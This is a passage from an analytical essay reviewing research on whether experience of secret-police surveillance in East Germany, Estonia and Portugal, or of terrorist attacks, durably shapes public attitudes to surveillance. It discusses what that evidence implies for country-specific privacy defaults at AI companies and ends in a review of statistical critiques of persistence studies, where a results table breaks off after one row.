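The two groups converged much more slowly after 2002 than before. Between 1997 and 2002, the adjusted gaps shrank by 4 to 7 points. In the next 15 years, only the gap on unemployment narrowed by a statistically significant amount. If the gap on support for the sick keeps shrinking at its pace since 2002, it will take 98 years from 2017 to close. This estimate is very rough, because small changes in such a slow trend would move the date by decades. Most of the convergence after 2002 came from younger people replacing older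 ones, not from individuals changing their minds.

The researchers also looked at people born between 1990 and 1999, who never lived in a divided Germany. Those whose parents came from the East wanted a stronger state than those whose parents came from the West, regardless of where they lived themselves, and children's answers resembled their parents'. This is the sort of evidence step 3 needs, because it identifies a way for an attitude to outlive the people who experienced the regime. However, part of the East-West gap may have a more current cause, since unemployment was higher in the eastern states. Adjusting for it reduces the estimated difference in 1997 by roughly a quarter to a third.

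Somebody can easily want a state that pays generous benefits and still fear one that reads people's messages. Trust in institutions is closer to the subject of surveillance, and Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, report earlier findings that it has converged between East and West Germans since reunification, although East Germans remain less trusting of other people. So the survival of a preference for a generous state for 27 years gives little reason to expect that a suspicion of state surveillance would survive too.

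### The objection that East and West already differed

All the East-West comparisons face a further problem, which is that the two populations were never alike to begin with. Becker and colleagues collected data for German counties from before the Second World War and compared those that later fell on either side of the border:

| | Later West Germany | Later East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 36% | 47% |
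| Vote for the Communist Party, December 1924 | 5% | 10% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25% | 41% |
| Protestant share of the population, 1925 | 49% | 91% |
| Communion attendances per 100 Protestants, around 1900–1910 | 55 | 39 |

The Allies agreed on the border in 1944, and it mostly followed the old boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces, which had distinct histories. The differences in the table also appear close to the border. Within 100 kilometres of it, for instance, the gap in the communist vote is larger than in Germany as a whole.

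The second difference is that East Germany paid much more in reparations after the war, 1,065 Reichsmarks per person compared with 23 in the West. The third is that about a fifth of the East German population left for the West between 1945 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. Compared with people who had always lived in the West, these migrants were better educated and more often self-employed, and they favoured a smaller role for the state. Their departure made the East more favourable to a strong state and the West less so, and would have done so even if communism had changed nobody's views.

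This objection most weakens the finding that East Germans want a stronger state. The area voted heavily for left-wing parties before it had a communist government, and many people who disagreed later moved away. Becker and colleagues think this may explain some of the gap between East and West, though they do not doubt that communism had some lasting effect on political preferences. The objection also applies to the finding that East Germans trust other people less, since low church attendance suggests that community life in the East was already weaker before the war.

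Defenders of the finding reply that the gap is larger for people who spent longer under the two systems, and that individuals' answers converged once they lived under the same one. A fixed difference from before the war would not produce convergence. This is a good reply, but it depends on the period from 1997 to 2002, because individuals' answers did not, on average, converge significantly after that. The pattern by age is also not decisive, because a left-wing tradition from before the war that weakened with each generation would also leave the largest gap among the oldest people.

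The objection mostly doesn't apply to studies that compare East Germans with each other, such as the Stasi study. Differences between Saxony and Bavaria in 1925 can't explain a difference between two neighbouring counties in the East. Flight to the West could still affect the results, but only if more people fled from one side of a district border than from the other.

Another study within the East, by Alexandra Avdeenko, looked at people who lived near the inner-German border, where the authorities forced whole villages to move and carried out frequent checks. As Becker and colleagues describe it, the successor to the ruling communist party later got fewer votes there than elsewhere in the East, although communists had done better there before the war. This study comes closer than the East-West comparisons to showing how living with intrusive security measures affects people. Those most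 exposed to these measures seem to have turned against the party responsible, but we don't know whether they also turned against such measures in general.

### Attitudes to surveillance in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden

In *The Surveillance Survival Paradox*, Kalmus, Figueiras and Bolin (2025) asked about surveillance itself in three countries with different pasts. Estonia was under Soviet rule until 1991, and its secret police could arrest people as well as watch them. Portugal was a right-wing dictatorship from 1926 to 1974, and its political police also used civilian informants. Sweden, a democracy throughout, served as the comparison.

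In autumn 2020, researchers surveyed 3,221 internet users from two generations, one born between 1946 and 1953 and the other between 1988 and 1995. They also interviewed 71 people from the same generations, individually or in small online groups. The older generation in Estonia and Portugal grew up under the old regimes, and the younger one mostly grew up after them.

The survey asked whether respondents knew or had heard of anyone whom the authorities had kept from travelling, studying or taking a job because of information they held about that person. As one would expect, older respondents said yes more often in Estonia (60 percent) and Portugal (45 percent) than in Sweden (18 percent).

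But *Who is afraid of dataveillance?* (Kalmus, Bolin and Figueiras, 2024) analysed the survey and found that experience of state surveillance was unrelated to tolerance of it today in all three countries. Tolerance here meant accepting that the authorities monitor online communication for certain purposes, such as preventing terrorist attacks. Older people were more tolerant of state surveillance, as were people who trusted institutions and were more obedient towards them. Younger people were more tolerant of data collection by companies.

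Older people were more tolerant of surveillance than younger people in Estonia, Portugal and Sweden, and the gap between generations was similar in all three countries. This is a problem for a simple version of the historical explanation. If growing up under a secret police made people wary of surveillance, older people in Estonia and Portugal should be less tolerant, relative to the young, than older people in Sweden. The similar gaps suggest an effect of age, or a generational difference across Europe, that has little to do with dictatorship.

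There are two reasons not to read too much into the lack of a relationship. First, the questions about experience also counted stories that respondents had merely heard. The "yes" group could therefore include both people whose careers the secret police had ended and people who had once heard about such a case, which would hide an effect of severe personal experience. Second, trust in institutions was one of the predictors. If the old regime made people distrust institutions, and distrust made them less tolerant, adjusting for trust would remove that part of the effect, a dilemma that makes persistence studies hard in general.

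### The surveillance survival paradox

In the interviews, Kalmus and colleagues noticed that, among older Estonians, several of those who had suffered most under Soviet surveillance were the most relaxed about surveillance now. One man, whom the Soviet authorities had banned from leaving the country for seven years, saw no point in starting to "whine" that somebody knew his details. A woman said she felt calm because she remembered how the Soviet state had watched people and saw nothing like it today.

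Kalmus and colleagues call this the "surveillance survival paradox". They argue that people compare today's surveillance with what they lived through. Under Soviet surveillance, someone could lose a university place or worse, so cameras and data collection in a democracy seem harmless, and people who survived the Soviet version expect to cope easily with them. The mechanism looked a little different in Portugal, where many older interviewees did not connect past surveillance with modern data collection at all. To them, surveillance meant the political police, and a company collecting data to sell things was not doing surveillance.

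If the paradox held generally, history would still affect attitudes, but in the opposite direction from what is usually assumed. A national default that assumed victims of a secret police want extra privacy would then be wrong about the people it was meant to respect.

But the evidence for this is thin. The paradox rests on a handful of interviews, and the much larger survey does not show it: people with more experience were no more tolerant than others. Older Swedes were also more tolerant than younger ones, though they had not lived through anything comparable. Kalmus and colleagues suggest that older Swedes had a point of comparison because they knew how harsh the neighbouring Soviet Union was. That might be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If living next to a secret police has much the same effect as living under one, it's unclear which older Europeans could serve as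 a comparison group.

The survey also covered only internet users, who are unusual among people in their seventies, and the people most afraid of being watched may have stayed offline or declined to take part. It covered two generations at a single point in time, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of being old from the effect of having been born around 1950. Kalmus and colleagues present the paradox as a hypothesis that probably applies only to some generations and regimes, which seems about right.

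### Worry about intelligence agencies in Estonia, Poland and Serbia

A survey in Estonia, Poland and Serbia came to a different result. Svenonius and Björklund (2016), in *Legacies of Surveillance in Post-Communist Societies*, started from a puzzle. They had expected modern surveillance to remind people of the communist kind, but in many of these countries the authorities were introducing new technology without much thought about how somebody might misuse it. Kovanič (2020), in *Individual Experiences of Surveillance*, describes the same thing in Slovakia, where cameras spread quickly around the turn of the millennium and met relatively little resistance. (Slovaks were nevertheless among the Europeans least supportive of surveillance powers in the 2016 survey, so a lack of protest doesn't imply approval.)

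Interviewers spoke face to face with 3,034 people in the winter of 2014 and spring of 2015. They read out methods that the communist secret services had used to gather information and asked whether respondents recalled being subjected to any of them. This is a better measure of personal experience than one that includes hearsay. Svenonius (2018), in *Legacies of Surveillance in Central and Eastern Europe*, compared how much the two groups worried about surveillance by intelligence agencies today:

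| | Low worry | Medium worry | High worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled being monitored | 37% | 27% | 36% |
| Did not | 46% | 31% | 23% |

The share of people with high worry differs by 13 percentage points. Svenonius reports that age, trust in institutions and perceptions of corruption can't explain the effect of having been monitored. People who recalled monitoring were also slightly more enthusiastic about democracy and felt more secure in general.

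The group was small, though. Svenonius's conference slides don't give its size, but the reported test statistic implies about 140 people if the figures are unweighted. The 36 percent would then have a margin of error of about 8 points. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap (p = 0.002), but the size of the gap is quite uncertain, and 140 people are too few for reliable comparisons between the three countries.

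It's also unclear whether the monitoring caused the worry. The secret services did not choose their targets at random, and somebody who joined the opposition in 1985 probably already distrusted intelligence agencies. Anxious people may also be more likely to remember or suspect being monitored. The comparison has nothing like the Stasi study's district borders to separate these possibilities.

The two surveys covered different questions, so this result may not contradict the finding from Estonia, Portugal and Sweden. In one, people said whether they accept monitoring for purposes such as preventing terrorism, and in the other, whether they worry about intelligence agencies. Svenonius points out that people can accept that surveillance is necessary and still worry about it. An Estonian who spent years under observation might want the police to catch terrorists and not mind street cameras,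 but still feel uneasy about the secret service. The difference could also come from how the surveys measured experience, or from the countries and age groups they covered.

If this reading is right, the personal legacy of a secret police would bear much more on whether an AI company should pass conversations to an intelligence agency than on whether it should keep them for its own purposes. It would also apply to a small minority. If about 140 of 3,034 people recall being monitored, that is under 5 percent of the population. Even if monitoring caused the whole 13-point difference, it would raise the national share of highly worried people by only about 0.6 points (0.13 × 4.6 percent). Any larger effect on national attitudes would have to come through family stories, schools or politics, from people who were never monitored or don't know that they were. The size of that indirect effect can't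 be estimated from these three countries' figures, because people who recall being monitored and people who don't would share it.

### Dignity and honour as a rival explanation

German caution about privacy may also come from a much older part of German history. In *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy* (2004), the legal scholar James Whitman compares the United States with France and Germany. He argues that Americans understand privacy mainly as liberty from the state, above all in their own homes, while continental Europeans understand it mainly as dignity, which includes control over one's image, name and reputation. For Europeans, the typical threat is a newspaper that publishes an embarrassing photograph or a company that sells personal details.

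Whitman traces the European idea of privacy to the law of honour. In earlier centuries, only people of high rank could expect others to respect their honour and the courts to protect it. France and Germany gradually extended that protection to everyone, a process Whitman calls "levelling up". On this view, German privacy law did not begin as a reaction to dictatorship, although dictatorship may have given Germans new reasons to value it.

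Whitman's account also appeals to history, though to a slow development in law and manners rather than a recent trauma, so it wouldn't defeat the argument from history as a whole. But the two accounts have different implications for an AI system. If German attitudes come from experience of the Stasi, a default that respects them should be especially careful about sharing conversations with the police. If they come from a concern for dignity, it should be at least as careful about exposing people to companies, employers and the public.

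The comparison of Germans with Americans fits Whitman's account better. In the facial recognition survey by Kostka and colleagues, Germans were much less accepting than Americans of private use, but not of government use. This is roughly what we would expect if Americans mainly fear the state and Germans object to exposure by anyone. France fits his account less well. The French share the tradition of honour, but in the 2016 survey of European countries they supported government surveillance more than average, while Germans supported it less. Whitman could answer that those questions were about the state, where dignity matters less, but then dignity doesn't explain German caution about the state either.

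Comparing East and West Germans is a more direct test, because they share the older history but differ in the recent one. The Stasi account predicts that East Germans are more opposed to state surveillance, especially those who were adults before 1989. The dignity account predicts little difference. It could also predict more concern about privacy in the West, where courts kept developing these rights. In 1983, for example, West Germany's constitutional court halted a census and recognised a right to decide how others use one's personal data.

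The available figures slightly favour the dignity account. In the same facial recognition survey, the small eastern sample was, if anything, slightly more accepting than the western one. Even allowing for sampling error, a large eastern aversion is unlikely, at least to this technology, but a small one is quite possible. A finding of no difference only weakly supports Whitman, because many other explanations, including one based on today's news coverage, also predict it.

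Asking the people in the Stasi study about surveillance would be a much better test. The Stasi account predicts that people from more heavily watched counties accept less state surveillance than people from just across the district border, while the dignity account predicts no such difference, since neighbours share the same older traditions. Settling the matter would require a larger sample than the original study had. Its standard errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations across the various attitudes, so an effect as small as the 0.08 estimated above could easily go undetected.

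## Studies of attitudes after terrorist attacks

The other half of the common explanation is that people who have lived through terrorist attacks accept more surveillance. Studies of particular attacks test this better than comparisons of countries do. They find that attacks shift opinion towards security, usually by a small amount and for weeks or months. Step 3 of the argument from history requires such changes to last for decades, but very few researchers have tested whether they do.

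### How researchers isolate the effect of an attack

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's underground trains and on a bus. Interviewers for the British Social Attitudes Survey visited homes from 31 May until November that year. Nobody chose an interview date with the bombings in mind, so researchers can treat them as a natural experiment and compare people who answered just before with people who answered just after.

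This design assumes that the same sorts of people answer before and after the attack, and that nothing else changes their opinions in the meantime. The second assumption is reasonable over a few days but harder to defend over months, when speeches, new laws and further attacks can also influence opinions. The design is therefore much better at showing that an effect exists than at showing how long it lasts.

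Another approach is to compare successful attacks with failed ones, such as a bomb that doesn't go off. Terrorists choose their targets and dates, so the places they attack may differ from other places to begin with, but whether the bomb explodes is largely luck. In simplified form, the model is

$$\text{attitude} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{after} + \beta_2\,\text{success} + \beta_3\,(\text{after} \times \text{success}) + \text{controls} + \text{noise}$$

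where *after* is 1 for people interviewed after the attack and *success* is 1 if the attack succeeded. β₁ is the change after a failed attack, β₂ is any difference that existed beforehand, and β₃ is the extra change after a successful attack. β₃ captures the whole effect of an attack only if failed attacks change nobody's mind.

A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies into a common unit and averages them. The average is more precise than any single study, but if most of the studies share a flaw, the average has it too.

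### How much attitudes change

Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* pooled 1,733 estimates from 326 studies conducted between 1985 and 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents. People who were exposed to terrorism, or worried or angry about it, were more hostile to outgroups such as Muslims and immigrants (an average correlation of 0.126). They were also more conservative, in a broad sense that includes support for tough security policies (0.131), and more attached to their nation and its leaders (0.090). Political scientists call this last reaction a rally-round-the-flag effect.

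These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.13 means that terrorism accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in an attitude. Godefroidt expresses it on a scale where people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, terrorism moves someone neutral about illegal immigrants from 50 to 43.

Exposure to terrorism had a somewhat higher correlation with support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties (*r* = 0.164). For two groups of equal size, this corresponds to a gap of 2*r*/√(1 − *r*²) = 0.33 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the unexposed group supports a surveillance measure, about 63 percent of the exposed group would support it.

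That would be a large change for a policy debate, but the figure is probably too high as an estimate of what attacks cause. The correlations depend heavily on how researchers measured exposure and on what kind of terrorism they studied:

| | Outgroup hostility | Conservative shift |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.126 | 0.131 |
| Correlational studies | 0.167 | 0.157 |
| Exposure to a specific attack or to news about it | 0.044 | 0.072 |
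| Islamist terrorism | 0.121 | 0.130 |
| Non-Islamist terrorism | 0.056 | 0.076 |

Almost half of the studies are cross-sectional. Many of these ask people in the same interview how worried they are about terrorism and which policies they favour. Worry may make people favour tougher policies, but people who favour tough policing may also pay more attention to threats, or the same newspapers may encourage both. Measures of exposure to a specific attack are less open to this problem, and their correlations with attitudes are less than half as large. With a correlation of 0.072, support in the example would rise from 50 to about 56 percent.

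The reason Islamist attacks have larger effects is less clear. Godefroidt suggests that people may react less to violence itself than to violence by members of a low-status outgroup, which politicians and journalists are also more likely to call terrorism. British survey respondents moved away from nationalist views after far-right attacks, which is consistent with this explanation. But only 2 percent of the pooled estimates concern the extreme right, so the comparison rests on little evidence. The difference between Islamist and other attacks matters for the argument from history because the long campaigns that Europeans remember, such as those in Northern Ireland and the Basque Country, were not Islamist. The average correlations may therefore not apply to them.

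The United States and Israel stand out mainly for outgroup hostility, where the correlations are 0.164 and 0.160, compared with 0.084 elsewhere. The rally effect is largely American (0.155 in the US and 0.004 in Israel), and much of it comes from support for President Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The country made no significant difference to the conservative shift, which includes views on civil liberties. Only seven of the 326 studies took place outside the West and Israel, so very little is known about people in Nigeria or Pakistan, who have experienced far more terrorism.

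Trust in institutions may not change after a typical attack. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* (Nägel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) examines all eight deadly jihadist attacks, in five countries, that happened during European Social Survey fieldwork and had enough interviews before and after them. Trust in the police, courts, parliament and politicians rose after some attacks, such as the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo, while trust in political institutions fell in Russia in 2012. The average effect was not significant. Nägel and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier European evidence that trust rises after attacks came from unusual cases.

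### Whether people have become desensitised

If people get used to terrorism, those in a country with many past attacks should react less to the next one. A later meta-analysis, which extends Godefroidt's data, tested this for Islamist terrorism in Western democracies with 837 estimates from 170 studies. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations across studies but 0.16 across attacks, because researchers have written most about the attacks with the largest effects.

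The studies provide little evidence that people became desensitised to terrorist attacks between 2001 and 2019. Reported effects shrank by about 0.01 standard deviations a year, but 63 percent of the studies from before 2005 took place in the US, where effects are larger, compared with only 22 percent of the later ones. After adjusting for whether a study took place in the US, the number of deaths and study design, the decline was 0.003 a year and no longer significant. Effects also differed little with the number of earlier attacks, in the same country or across the West.

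This is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. The reported p-value (0.44) implies a margin of error of about 0.008 a year, so the data are also compatible with a decline of 0.01 a year, which would remove most of the average effect over 18 years.

The same researchers also compared two attacks at London Bridge, in June 2017 and November 2019, using answers from tens of thousands of visitors to a website that matches voters with parties. Support for tough security policies rose by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations in the first days after the 2017 attack and by 0.12 to 0.13 after the 2019 attack. The difference between the two increases was mostly not significant, and the questions on security had changed slightly. This comparison is more precise, but it covers only two and a half years in one country.

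If people don't become desensitised, frequent attacks could make a country look permanently different even if no single attack has a lasting effect. Each attack would raise support for surveillance for a while, and the next would come before that support had faded. Surveys would then find high support in countries with a lot of terrorism, but it would fall once the attacks stopped. So if people react just as strongly to each new attack, that is not evidence for step 3.

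### How long the effects last

Godefroidt found only 22 longitudinal studies, 7 percent of the total. The average correlation between exposure and outgroup hostility was 0.062 in studies that measured hostility at least a day after exposure, compared with 0.143 in studies with no delay. This suggests that reactions fade, but the comparison is between different studies, not the same people over time. Three other studies address duration more directly.

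The first study compares successful and failed attacks in 30 European countries between 2002 and 2017. On the day after a successful attack, people rated their life satisfaction about 0.25 points lower on a 0–10 scale, more than half the loss associated with being unemployed. The effect was significant for 11 days. Attacks had no detectable effect, even at first, on satisfaction with the government, trust in other institutions or attitudes to migrants.

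These null results cover all kinds of attacks, including many that few people outside the area noticed, so they don't rule out a reaction to a major one. The study also relies on the assumption that failed attacks leave attitudes unchanged, which is supported by the fact that web searches for "terrorism" did not rise after them. But Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard, in *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?*, looked at three foiled plots against aircraft that got wide coverage in Britain, and found that they made people think the risk had grown. The increase in the first week was about 40 percent smaller than after deadly attacks. When a failed attack gets that much attention, comparing it with a successful one understates the effect of terrorism.

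Bove and colleagues' main results come from monthly surveys of about 1,300 British people, which asked whether the risk of terrorism to British citizens was getting better or worse. The share who answered "worse" rose from about 52 percent to more than 75 percent in the first days after three deadly attacks, and was still above its old level after 120 days. However, most of this lasting increase comes from the London bombings of 2005. After the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, perceptions of risk rose by a similar amount but were back at or near their old level after about a month.

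Even for London, we can't be sure that the first attack kept people worried. On 21 July 2005, two weeks after it, four more men tried to set off bombs on London's transport system. Only the detonators exploded, but people who thought in September that the risk had grown may have been reacting to either attack or to both.

Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021), in *Wait and see?*, studied support for policies that limit privacy, such as tapping phones and emails and compulsory identity cards, or suspects' legal rights, such as detention without charge and torture. They used the British survey that was under way when the bombs exploded. In the first week, people thought another attack much more likely, but their support for these policies didn't change significantly. Support rose by about 0.4 standard deviations over the rest of the first month and remained higher in later interviews.

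The apparent delay is partly due to sample size, since the estimate for the first week uses only about 240 people. Answers to all eight questions moved towards restriction that week, and the privacy index rose by 0.24 points, compared with 0.59 in the following weeks. If 0.59 points is about 0.4 standard deviations, 0.24 is about 0.16, which is very close to the immediate reaction to the 2017 London Bridge attack. So people probably did not wait a week before changing their minds. There is better evidence that support for restrictions kept growing after the first week. If fear were the only cause, support should have fallen.

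Epifanio and colleagues think media coverage shaped people's views. In the first week, newspapers mostly described what had happened, and they discussed counterterrorism policy more in the weeks that followed. Prime Minister Tony Blair's speech on 5 August, which announced twelve measures, made no visible difference. The match between coverage and opinion is only descriptive, so other explanations are possible. If they are right, the attack changed people's values only through a public debate that could have gone differently, which complicates step 2. University graduates didn't change their views during the period, so even this large attack didn't produce a uniform national reaction.

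There is also only weak evidence that the change lasted into the fifth month, though the evidence for the second month is good. The survey ran until 24 November, but most of its interviews took place by September, and the estimate for the later period averages all responses after 6 August.

| What researchers measured | Attacks | First reaction | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | Successful attacks in 30 countries | Down 0.25 points out of 10 | 11 days |
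| Satisfaction with government, views on migrants | Successful attacks in 30 countries | None detected | – |
| Belief that the risk is growing | London 2005 | Large rise | At least four months |
| Belief that the risk is growing | Glasgow 2007, London 2013 | Large rise | About a month |
| Support for curbs on rights | London 2005 | Small and uncertain, then larger | At least two months |

These results mostly concern different things, so they can all be true. Someone can recover their good mood in two weeks, still expect another attack in October, and support phone tapping because of that expectation. The size of the attack also matters, since the longest-lasting effects come from the attack that killed 52 people.

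Some of these outcomes are beliefs about facts rather than values. One is the belief that the risk has grown, which was reasonable after July 2005. If support for surveillance rises because people think an attack is more likely, they may be applying the same values to new information. A default behaviour based on that support would need to change back when the threat passed.

### Evidence over decades

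The best long-run study of terrorism is *Long-Term Effects of Political Violence on Attitudes* (Klor, Lahad and Zussman, 2025), a survey of more than 9,000 Israelis in early 2023, about 18 years after the end of the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000–2005. Respondents reported where they had lived since 1985. Their exposure was measured by the number of people killed in attacks where they lived at the time, so, as in the Stasi study, later moves don't distort the comparison.

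People from places with more deaths were more opposed to negotiations with the Palestinians and to a two-state solution, and more likely to have voted for a right-wing party in 2022. People with one standard deviation more exposure were 0.05 standard deviations more opposed. If half of the less exposed people opposed negotiations, about 52 percent of the more exposed people would.

Like the comparison of East German counties, this local comparison leaves out any effect shared by the whole country, which the attacks could have had because Israelis everywhere followed them on the news. In monthly polls of Jewish Israelis, opposition to the Oslo peace accords rose from 30 to 50 percent after the uprising began, and opposition to peace talks stayed high when the violence subsided. This change is much larger than the local effect, but it is harder to attribute to terrorism because peace talks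 at Camp David had collapsed two months before the uprising. Klor and colleagues therefore base their causal claim on the local comparison. Because the conflict never ended, their study shows that attitudes can last through a quieter period, but not whether they would last in peacetime. The study also measured views on a two-state solution rather than on whether the police should read people's messages.

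Klor and colleagues knew of only one other study that followed the political effects of terrorism on ordinary people for so long. It covered relatives and neighbours of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks and found that their political behaviour was still different twelve years later.

*Fear of the dark* (Borghi, Braga and Scervini, 2020) combines the World Values Survey with a database of terrorist attacks since 1970, covering 107 countries. It tests whether people who were between 15 and 25 during a period of frequent terrorism trust others less as adults. Psychologists call these the impressionable years, because values seem to form then and change less afterwards. The study compares generations within each country, relative to the same generations elsewhere, so long-standing distrust in a country doesn't affect the result.

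One standard deviation more terrorism in those years was associated with 0.019 standard deviations less trust. The effect was not significant in democracies, and it appeared only in countries that had experienced an armed conflict since 1970. A generation that grew up with frequent terrorism often also grew up with economic collapse or a violent state, and the adjustments may not fully account for these.

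The results on age also differ somewhat between versions. In the 2020 version, attacks in adulthood also reduced trust, though less than attacks in youth. The published version, Borghi, Braga and Scervini (2026), again covers about 210,000 people, but in a summary for Bocconi University, Michela Braga reports no effect of attacks in childhood or adulthood.

For the European campaigns that people most often cite as formative, the evidence is thinner still:

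- **Northern Ireland.** The clearest long-run finding is about health. According to *The legacy of the Northern Irish ‘Troubles’ and disability rolls* (2025), people aged 50 to 64 who were exposed to the conflict are 21 percent more likely to receive a disability benefit. Surveys of attitudes are snapshots, and they differ in emphasis. Social Change Initiative's *Values & Attitudes In Northern Ireland* reports limited evidence of widespread political polarisation 25 years after the peace agreement of 1998, while Political Violence at Glance's *Perceptions in Northern Ireland* reports that sectarianism still shapes attitudes.
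- **The Basque Country.** Ubani surveyed 1,067 Basque students in December 2020, two years after the separatist group ETA dissolved, and most rejected political violence. Without a comparison group, this can't show what ETA's campaign did to their views. Criado, Herreros Vázquez and colleagues (2024), in *The Long Shadow of Violence*, study the opposite direction of cause, arguing that distrust left over from earlier civil wars helped to produce support for terrorism.
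- **Italy.** A long-run study of young Italians concerns corruption, not the bombings and shootings of the 1970s and 1980s. Aassve, Daniele and Le Moglie found that people who first voted around the time of the corruption scandal of 1992–1994 still had less trust in institutions 25 years later. So a national shock can leave a lasting mark on the young, and researchers can detect it. Nobody seems to have done the same for Italy's years of political violence.

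None of this evidence measures attitudes to surveillance or privacy. Hardly anyone has studied whether terrorism has a lasting effect on them, so an effect can't be ruled out. A company that set a low threshold for reporting users in Spain or Northern Ireland because of past terrorism would be guessing. It might guess in the wrong direction, because many people in such places also remember searches, detentions and informers.

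### Laws that outlast the mood

A brief change in opinion can still have a lasting effect if a government passes a law in the meantime. The law normally stays in force until repealed, even if public support fades. Blair announced his twelve measures within a month of the London bombings, while support for such measures was high.

*Counterterrorist Legislation and Respect for Civil Liberties* (Shor, Baccini and colleagues, 2017) uses a database of nearly 2,000 counterterrorism laws from 219 countries and territories, the oldest from 1798. The database records when countries adopted each law, but not how long it lasted or whether people continued to support it. Many of the laws are also poor evidence of a country's own experience. Three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United Nations Security Council called on all countries to adopt measures against terrorism, and governments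 often copy their neighbours even when they face little threat.

The text of a law also does not show how a state treats its citizens. Shor and colleagues compared new laws with later restrictions on speech, religion, assembly and movement between 1976 and 2009. In moderately repressive countries, restrictions increased after a new law. The increase was smaller in countries that had respected these freedoms. In highly repressive countries, where governments have little need for a law to restrict freedoms, restrictions decreased.

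Laws may also sustain attitudes. Epifanio and colleagues cite American research in which people became more supportive of harsh measures once these were in place, and many Americans still support the measures of the Bush years. In that case the law would now be sustaining an attitude that the attack first caused, so repeal might change people's minds even though the history stayed the same.

If a country's law required chatbot companies to report threats of violence, an AI provider would have to report the man who writes about his manager, even if people there no longer wanted the law. Without such a law, the provider would have to show that people there hold the value today, and a wave of attacks thirty years ago would not be enough evidence.

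## Statistical tests of claims that the past persists

Economists have traced present attitudes to events much older than the Stasi or the Second Intifada, but the usual statistical tests find connections between unrelated things far too often, and most of the famous results look much weaker after a correction. These results matter here because, if a medieval massacre could influence votes 600 years later, it would hardly be surprising if a secret police still shaped attitudes after 35 years.

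### Two classic findings

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) combined records of slaves' ethnic origins with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people from 185 ethnic groups in 17 African countries. By the end of the slave trade, people had reason to fear those closest to them. Almost 20 percent of the 144 former slaves a missionary interviewed in Sierra Leone in the 1840s had been sold by relatives or friends. Nunn and Wantchekon think distrust became a useful rule of thumb that parents passed on. They compare the situation to East Germany, where turning on others was also a way to protect oneself.

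People whose ethnic group lost more members to the slave trade now have less trust in relatives, neighbours, local government and other people in general. One standard deviation more slave exports is associated with trust that is 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. Slave exports account for only about 1 percent of the variation in trust in neighbours. To check whether the slave trade was the cause, the study also uses distance from the coast, where the ships were. African groups from further inland are more trusting, but in Europe and Asia distance from the coast has no significant relationship with trust.

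The other classic study, Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated*, compared 325 German towns. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, people in many towns, but not all, accused their Jewish neighbours of poisoning wells and murdered them. The study found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in towns that had a pogrom during the plague. The Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was about 1.5 times as high in those towns, although the party won only 2.6 percent nationally.

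### Why neighbouring places are not independent

A standard significance test treats every town as a separate piece of evidence. But neighbouring towns share a climate, an economy, a dialect and often a religion, so they tend to be alike in most things that researchers measure. This is called spatial autocorrelation. If *n* towns each have variance σ² and the average correlation between two towns is *r*, then

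$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\,r\right]$$

With 250 towns and an *r* of only 0.08, the term in brackets is about 21, so the 250 towns provide roughly as much information about the average as 12 independent towns would.

Conley and Kelly (2024) show in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* what this does to a regression. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome". They generated the two variables separately, so the variables were unrelated, but they made nearby towns similar on both. Their settings imply a correlation of about 0.44 between towns a tenth of the square's width apart, and only 0.03 between towns half the width apart.

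The simulation then regressed the outcome on the historical variable and repeated this many times. The usual measure of success is the t-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With independent observations and no real effect, it exceeds 2 in either direction about 5 percent of the time. In the simulation it exceeded 2 in 38 percent of cases, 3 in 21 percent and 4 in 8 percent. A researcher would need a t-statistic of about 4.4 for a true 5 percent risk of a false positive, and 5.9 for a 1 percent risk.

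Real data are often worse, because they also contain broad trends, such as the differences between northern and southern Italy. Any two things that change steadily from north to south will be correlated, whether or not one caused the other. Comparisons of post-communist countries with the rest of Europe have the same problem, because the post-communist countries lie next to each other. Anything else that differs between Eastern and Western Europe can look like a legacy of communism, and there are far fewer independent observations than countries.

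### The placebo test and the corrected regression

Conley and Kelly replace a study's historical variable with computer-generated noise that has a similar spatial pattern, and rerun the regression many times. If the noise often predicts the outcome as well as the real variable does, the original result is weak evidence. An ordinary placebo test shuffles the real values among places, for example by giving Sweden's value to Argentina. This destroys the similarity between neighbours, which can make unrelated variables appear correlated.

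The noise can also be used to check each study's method, since only about 5 percent of these placebo regressions should be significant at the 5 percent level. For 21 of the 24 original regressions that could be checked this way, more than 10 percent of the placebo regressions were significant at that level.

Their corrected regression is, in simplified form,

$$\text{outcome}_i = \beta \times \text{history}_i + \text{controls} + \text{surface}(\text{latitude}_i, \text{longitude}_i) + \text{noise}_i$$

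The surface is a smooth, flexible function that picks up broad geographical patterns, so β depends on the variation that remains. Conley and Kelly then divide the map into a few large regions, usually four, and calculate the standard error as if observations were independent only when they are in different regions. With four regions, a t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 to be significant at the 5 percent level, instead of the usual 1.96.

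They applied this to one leading regression from each of 30 persistence studies in major journals. Two remained significant at the 5 percent level and two more at the 10 percent level. The table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect:

| Historical variable and modern outcome | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish Inquisition and income | <0.001 | 0.03 |
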